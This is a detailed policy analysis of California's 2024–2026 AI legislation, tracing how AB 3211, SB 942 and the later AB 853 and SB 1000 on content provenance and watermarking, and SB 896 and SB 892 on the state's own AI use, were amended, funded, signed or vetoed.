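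Hyperdimensional also warned that platforms could label fakes stripped of their provenance data as authentic, giving users a false sense of security. This was partly wrong, because the June text called for an "unknown provenance" label in such cases. But the text also required platforms to let users sign content as non-synthetic, so a user could have falsely signed a fake.

### The Senate amendments and the end of AB 3211

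Wicks's bill became milder in two stages, which the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) show. In June, the start date moved to July 1, 2026, and the maximum penalty fell to $500,000. The Senate floor amendments of August 22 then rewrote most of the bill:

- AI companies could use metadata or fingerprints instead of watermarks, as long as the provenance data was difficult to remove. Text was no longer covered.
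- Only systems that could produce realistic images, video or audio remained in the bill, which let the DNA model out.
- The fingerprint database, the audited risk reports and the rule that chatbots get a user's consent before every conversation all disappeared.
- Platforms had to label only the provenance data they could read, and no longer had to hunt for unmarked AI content. The threshold for a large platform rose from 1 million to 2 million Californian users.
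- Hosting sites could offer any model that allowed its provider to add provenance data.

On August 23, the Senate cut the maximum penalty again, to $100,000, and let AI companies refuse to share test reports with universities if sharing them would weaken the companies' marks.

Two days later, OpenAI and Adobe were listed as supporters. In April the privacy committee had listed only advocacy groups in support, including the bill's sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED). Neither company had been listed as an opponent. The official record does not give their reasons for supporting the bill, but the amendments are the most likely explanation. Adobe helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for signed metadata, and OpenAI had announced that it would add that metadata to ChatGPT's images. The August text accepted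 metadata as a method, so it would have required both companies to do something close to what they were already doing. Digimarc and Steg.AI, which sell watermarking technology and so had a commercial interest in the bill, also supported it.

The trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce were still opposed on August 25, as was the advocacy group Oakland Privacy.

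On August 31, Senator Lena Gonzalez had AB 3211 moved to the inactive file, where it died. The record contains no reason for the move. Time was less of an obstacle than it was for AB 2930, because AB 3211's final text had been public for eight days. The industry's opposition and the cost estimate may both have mattered. But by then the Legislature had passed SB 942, which covered what the two bills had in common and did not require any state department to run a new program. A second law with different marks, penalties and dates for the same companies would have been hard to defend. Wicks's next bill on the subject amended SB 942 rather than creating a separate law.

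### What the committee changed in SB 942

The March 20 version of SB 942 would have required AI companies to register with the Department of Technology, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). The bill no longer included this requirement when it reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

On August 15 the committee passed SB 942 by 11 to 0, with four members not voting and with author's amendments "to delay implementation and make technical changes". The California Legislature's texts of July 3 (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2024) and August 19 show what the amendments changed.

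| Provision | July 3 | August 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | None stated | January 1, 2026 |
| Content covered | Images, video, audio "or other digital content" | Images, video and audio |
| Parts that AI made or altered | Detection tool and latent disclosure must identify them | No duty |
| Information in the latent disclosure | Always required | Required where technically feasible |
| Detection tool | Company must create it and offer it on its website and any mobile app | Company must make it available free and open to the public |
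| User feedback on the tool | Company must use it in any improvements | Company must use relevant feedback |
| Lawsuits against licensees | District attorneys among those who can sue | District attorneys removed |

The committee also added definitions of "latent" and "manifest". A California law with no stated start date normally takes effect on the following January 1, so the delay gave companies an extra year.

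Some of the other changes were technical. Removing "other digital content" settled whether the bill covered text, which the privacy committee's staff had asked Becker to clarify in June. But dropping the duty to identify altered parts meant the public would get less information. If someone used AI to insert a politician into a real photograph of a rally, the July version would have let viewers find out that the politician had been added. The August version would tell them only that AI had made or altered the picture. None of these changes obviously saved the state money.

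On August 23 the Assembly amended the bill again. The amendments let companies limit access to the tool for security reasons, required the latent disclosure to include the information only where this was "reasonable" as well as feasible, and exempted video games, films and similar entertainment that users do not create.

LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) records that the Assembly passed SB 942 by 73 to 0 on August 28. The lack of opposition suggests that the four Republicans who had abstained in committee two weeks earlier had objected to voting on amendments they had not read, not to the bill itself. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Newsom signed the bill on September 19.

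Under the signed law, companies that license an AI system to others also had to require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. They had to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had removed that ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) presents this as a relatively gentle way to regulate open models. Anyone who downloads one can still remove the ability to add disclosures, but then loses the legal right to use the model.

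Oakland Privacy had questioned the detection tools because one well-known tool labeled parts of the United States Constitution as likely AI-generated. That criticism applies to tools that rely on a text's style. SB 942 requires a company to recognize only pictures, video and audio made by its own system, which is easier because the company knows what marks it added and can store fingerprints of everything the system produces.

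### How the two bills merged

In 2025 Wicks introduced AB 853, which added much of AB 3211 to Becker's law. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). The bill postponed AI companies' duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026, to match the timetable of the European Union's AI Act, according to the National Law Review.

From January 1, 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to detect provenance data in standard formats and show it to users. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that this data includes whether AI generated or altered the content, the name of the system or device, and any digital signature. Users must be able to view or download the data. A social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass messaging service counts as large if it has more than 2 million monthly users in any location, while AB 3211 counted only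 users in California. TechInformed reports that sites offering AI systems for download also have duties from January 1, 2027, and makers of cameras, phones and recorders have duties from January 1, 2028.

The AI companies' duties began on August 2, 2026, as planned. Becker compared the required data to a "nutrition list" of what went into a piece of content, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. But he was already rewriting the law. His SB 1000, an urgency measure, became law and took effect on September 30, 2026, so the original rules were in force for less than two months.

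The enacted text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), removes the threshold of 1 million users. Any company or person whose generative AI system is open to the public in California must now mark the images, video and audio the system makes or alters, as far as technically feasible. The law therefore covers the small developers that SB 942 exempted and AB 3211 would have covered. It makes compliance easier for them by letting them send users to a third party's tool, now called a disclosure verification tool. It also exempts minor edits such as cropping and color changes.

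A company that learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules can now send the licensee a notice instead of ending its access. If the licensee neither fixes the problem nor stops using the system, the company must report it to the Attorney General. The company does not have to monitor its licensees. This suits open models, whose developers usually do not know who has downloaded them.

SB 1000 also deletes the duty to offer a visible label. Becker argued that such labels lead people to assume anything unlabeled is authentic. CITED disagreed and told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) hearing that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. CITED is right about convenience, but users could always choose whether to add the label, so the people most likely to deceive others would not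 have used it, and honest users can still write a caption.

SB 1000 also closes a gap between Becker's law and Wicks's. AB 853 requires platforms to read data only if it follows widely adopted standards, but Becker said that the 2024 law did not ensure that AI companies' marks would follow them. A company could have obeyed the law with a mark that no social network would read. The bill requires the latent disclosure to comply with recognized industry standards or work with them, and to state whether the system created or altered the content.

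Disability Rights California raised a problem that nobody had addressed in 2024. People with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own, and a mark could label their words as synthetic or reveal their disability. The group wanted an exemption for such tools. Becker feared that others would abuse an exemption and instead proposed a mark identifying assistive technology. Critics could say that this mark would also reveal the user's disability. The final law postpones the requirement for the assistive-technology mark to 2029 and delays the act's application to assistive systems.

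As of December 2026, the generator that made the picture of the bridge must mark it, whatever the generator's size. From January 2027, a large social network must show the data in the mark. If whoever posted the picture has removed the data, the network will have nothing to show. Becker acknowledged in 2026 that some marking methods still could not withstand file compression or deliberate attacks.

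## SB 896 and SB 892: rules for the state's own use of AI

SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, and SB 892, by Senator Steve Padilla, set rules for state agencies rather than companies. SB 896 dealt with how agencies use generative AI, and SB 892 with how they buy software that helps make decisions about people. Both passed the Senate with no votes against. Agencies would have paid most of the cost from their own budgets, so the Assembly Appropriations Committee's amendments to these two bills are the most likely to have been purely about money.

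### The 2023 executive order

On September 6, 2023, Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, ordering state agencies to study generative AI and start using it carefully. According to CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024), a collection of the bill's versions and committee analyses, agencies had to report on the technology's best uses and its risks, analyze threats to the energy system, write purchasing guidelines, set up "sandboxes" for testing AI tools, and train staff. The first report came out in November 2023 and interim purchasing guidelines in March 2024. By February 2024 the state was working on five trials, including one on tax advice and two on traffic congestion and fatal crashes.

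Dodd introduced SB 896, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, in January 2024 to put most of the executive order, which a later governor could withdraw, into law. "The executive order was a good framework," his press secretary, Paul Payne, said in StateScoop's *California ‘AI Accountability Act’ would watch state government, urge private regulations*. Dodd's similar 2023 bill, SB 313, would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it.

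SB 896 would have gone beyond the order by requiring agencies to tell people when they were communicating with AI and to evaluate any automated decision system before adopting it. If the system was high-risk, for example because it affected access to housing or health care, the agency's director or a deputy would have had to approve it, and the agency would have had to keep monitoring it.

By July the bill had lost its evaluation rule and covered only generative AI. It no longer covered software that scores people without generating text, which may matter more to someone applying for benefits than who wrote the letter they receive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024) explains that the committee then gave the California Privacy Protection Agency a part in the report, the guidelines and the training. The governor's order had given that agency no direct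 role.

### What the August amendments removed

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 896 with author's amendments to narrow its scope. The table compares the bill's text before and after the amendments.

| Subject | July 3 | August 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | Four agencies write a report and update it as needed | Three departments update the report that the order already required |
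| Analysis of threats to infrastructure | Every two years; energy first, with a strategy for other sectors | "As appropriate"; all critical infrastructure |
| Who receives that analysis | Governor and Legislature | Governor; the Legislature gets a yearly summary |
| Guidelines on buying and using generative AI | Required | No duty |
| Guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities | Required | No duty |
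| Inventory of high-risk uses | Within 60 days of a request | No duty |
| Sandboxes for pilot projects | Required | No duty |
| Staff training and criteria for judging effects on jobs | Required | No duty |
| Looking for useful applications; legal review of regulations | Required | Required |
| Telling people that AI wrote a message | All direct communication | Only communication about government services and benefits |

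On August 7, before the amendments, the committee's staff estimated that the bill could cost tens of millions of dollars a year or more in total, because it could affect over 200 state bodies. The Air Resources Board alone expected to spend about $2.4 million a year. The next table compares that estimate with the one for the amended bill.

| State body | August 7 estimate | After the amendments |
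|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | $2.7 million in the first year, then $3.9 million a year | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Office of Data and Innovation | $1.74 million a year | Unknown, potentially significant |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | $710,000 a year | None listed |
| Department of Human Resources | None listed | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Office of Emergency Services | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, potentially significant |
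| Department of General Services | Unknown, potentially significant | None listed |
| Government Operations Agency | None reported, but possibly hundreds of thousands a year | Possibly absorbable |
| All agencies that use generative AI | Possibly tens of millions a year or more | Unknown, probably significant |

The later estimate gives no dollar figures for any of these bodies, so the saving can't be calculated from it. But the amendments clearly reduced costs, because the first three bodies in the table had asked for a total of 26 continuing positions, mostly for work that the amendments deleted.

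Much of that work would continue because the governor's order still required it. The Office of Data and Innovation had already lent staff to the effort and planned to replace them with permanent employees if the bill passed. The state avoided a lasting legal duty to pay for the work, but a governor can now drop the sandboxes or the training without the Legislature's consent.

The loss of the inventory mattered less because AB 302, a 2023 law, already required the Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that agencies use. That list, however, would not necessarily include every risky use of generative AI.

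Other cuts are hard to explain by cost. The amendments deleted a statement that the state's example should encourage private companies to adopt the same safeguards, and another urging the privacy agency to regulate automated decisions. Neither required anyone to act. Sending the Legislature a summary instead of the full threat analysis does not obviously save money either, although there is a reasonable security argument for limiting who reads about weaknesses in the power grid.

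### The law and its duties

The Assembly passed SB 896 by 76 votes to 0 on August 26. All four Republicans who had not voted in committee eleven days earlier voted for it. The amended text had been public for a week by then. The Senate agreed 39 to 0 two days later, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024) is most specific about messages to the public. If a department uses a chatbot to answer questions about food benefits, an AI disclaimer must stay on the screen throughout the conversation. A letter or email written by AI must begin with the disclaimer, and a phone call must begin and end with it. Each message must also explain how to reach a human employee, or link to a page that does.

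The law contains no penalty and assigns no one to enforce these rules. It also leaves unclear whether an agency must label a letter that AI drafted and an employee rewrote. The Office of Emergency Services must analyze threats only "as appropriate", but the Legislature must receive a summary of the analysis every year.

Some of the required work had begun before the law took effect. In his signing message, which appears in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (Chaptered)* (2024), Newsom described the emergency office's work with developers of the most advanced AI models on risks to energy infrastructure. The office had also brought power companies together to share information about threats. Newsom told it to assess water systems in the coming year and communications soon afterward. The message predates the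 law's start, so it doesn't show whether agencies have since updated the report, sent the yearly summaries or labeled their messages.

### SB 892 and the ban on contracts

Padilla, who also wrote the research hub bill, SB 893, wanted to use the state's purchasing power. As introduced, his SB 892 would have barred the state from buying AI services after August 1, 2025 unless the provider met standards for safety, privacy and nondiscrimination. Later versions focused on automated decision systems. CalMatters' *SB 892* (2024) has the text of each version.

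Under the final text, the Department of Technology would have had to write a procurement standard before a state department could buy, for example, a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. The standard would have had to cover a system's accuracy, how understandable its results are, whether its data was lawfully obtained, and how someone might misuse it, and to include an assessment of how the system's errors would affect people and a list of uses for which the state would never buy a system.

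The department's contract would then have had to include a completed risk assessment of the scoring program and a procedure for monitoring failures. The vendor would have needed permission before installing upgrades and, under the standard, could not have trained its own products on the claimants' data. Claimants would have been told about the system and how to appeal or opt out. The Senate Appropriations Committee exempted public agencies from AB 2930, but these terms would have imposed some of the same requirements, at least for software that the state bought.

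To make sure the standard got written, the bill banned agencies from buying any such system until the regulations existed. The July 3 version gave no start date for the ban, so it would have begun when the law took effect, normally on January 1, 2025. But the Department of Technology could not begin writing its standard until either the privacy agency adopted its own regulations on automated decisions or the Legislature passed a broad law on the subject. AB 2930 might have been that law, but it did not pass, and the privacy agency's regulations took effect only in January 2026, so the ban would probably have lasted well over a year.

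The August 19 text fixed most of this. It postponed the ban to January 1, 2027, exempted projects the annual budget approved before then, and let the Department of Technology start at once. According to CalMatters' transcript of the August 15 hearing, Wicks announced the delay separately from the author's amendments, which suggests the committee asked for it.

The delay removed the risk that the ban would disrupt services in the next two budgets, but some risk remained after that. The committee's staff warned that if the department missed the 2027 deadline and contracts for systems already in use expired during the ban, the costs could be much higher than those of a pause in new purchases. Letting the department start immediately brought its own expenses forward. It expected to spend about $2.7 million in the first year, mostly on consultants, and $3.2 million a year afterward. The Department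 of General Services expected to spend another $510,000 a year.

The amendments also replaced a list of covered fields, such as employment and housing, with a general definition of systems that materially affect people, much like the definition AB 2930 received on August 28. This change probably brought more purchases under the bill, which would have raised its cost.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 892 by 75 to 0 on August 28. The Senate approved the final version on August 31 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 892*, 2024).

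Business groups then asked the governor to veto SB 892. *SB 892 (Padilla) Public Contracts* (2024), a coalition letter of September 11 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that the bill would stop all purchases of automated decision systems until the regulations were complete. Opponents had also told the Legislature that the exemption for projects in the budget would not work, since the budget process does not approve every project individually. They worried about the bill's effect on trials under the governor's order, such as those on road congestion and inspections of health facilities.

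This point about the exemption is good, and so is their complaint that the bill treated low-risk systems like dangerous ones. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported SB 892, even though it had made a similar complaint about AB 2930. The Security Industry Association's *Update on California AI Measures After Conclusion of the 2024 Regular Legislative* (2024) exaggerates by suggesting that the bill covered almost any modern software, because the definition excluded calculators, databases, spam filters and antivirus programs, as well as any system that did not materially affect people.

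Newsom vetoed SB 892 on September 20. In his *SB 892 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that the bill would disrupt work under way through AB 302 and his executive order, causing "implementation delays and higher expenses for critical projects". He also objected to "new and ongoing General Fund costs not included in the 2024 Budget Act".

The objection about delay is stronger than the one about cost, because every purchase after 2026 would have needed the new assessment and contract terms. Newsom had some control over the ban, since the Department of Technology is part of his administration and had more than two years to finish the regulations. The cost objection is weaker because nine days after vetoing SB 892 he signed SB 896, which also drew on the General Fund and had no reliable cost estimate. But the amended SB 896 let his departments decide how much work to do, while SB 892 would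 have required specific terms in their contracts. That difference probably mattered more to him than a few million dollars a year.

### Fiscal or political

Most of the committee's changes to SB 896 appear to have been made for fiscal reasons. They removed the duties for which agencies had requested staff, and no organization had registered opposition to the bill, so there is no sign of outside pressure to weaken it. The delay to SB 892's ban was also at least partly fiscal, since an immediate ban could have interrupted services at an unknown cost. The delay addressed one of the industry's complaints too, but not well enough to win the industry's support.

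The label does not fit everything the committee adopted. SB 892's wider definition probably added to the state's costs, and removing SB 896's statements about private companies and the privacy agency saved nothing. Cutting that agency out of SB 896 did save $710,000 a year, but also left the work to departments under the governor, who would decide whether to sign the bill.

The cost figures deserve some caution because they came largely from the agencies that the bills would have bound, and an agency that dislikes a new duty has a reason to overestimate its cost. The Department of Technology gave a credible reason for its large consulting budgets, which is that private employers pay AI specialists two or three times as much as the state does. But the committee had no independent estimate to check these requests against, so even its plainly fiscal amendments relied on what the executive branch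 said it would need.
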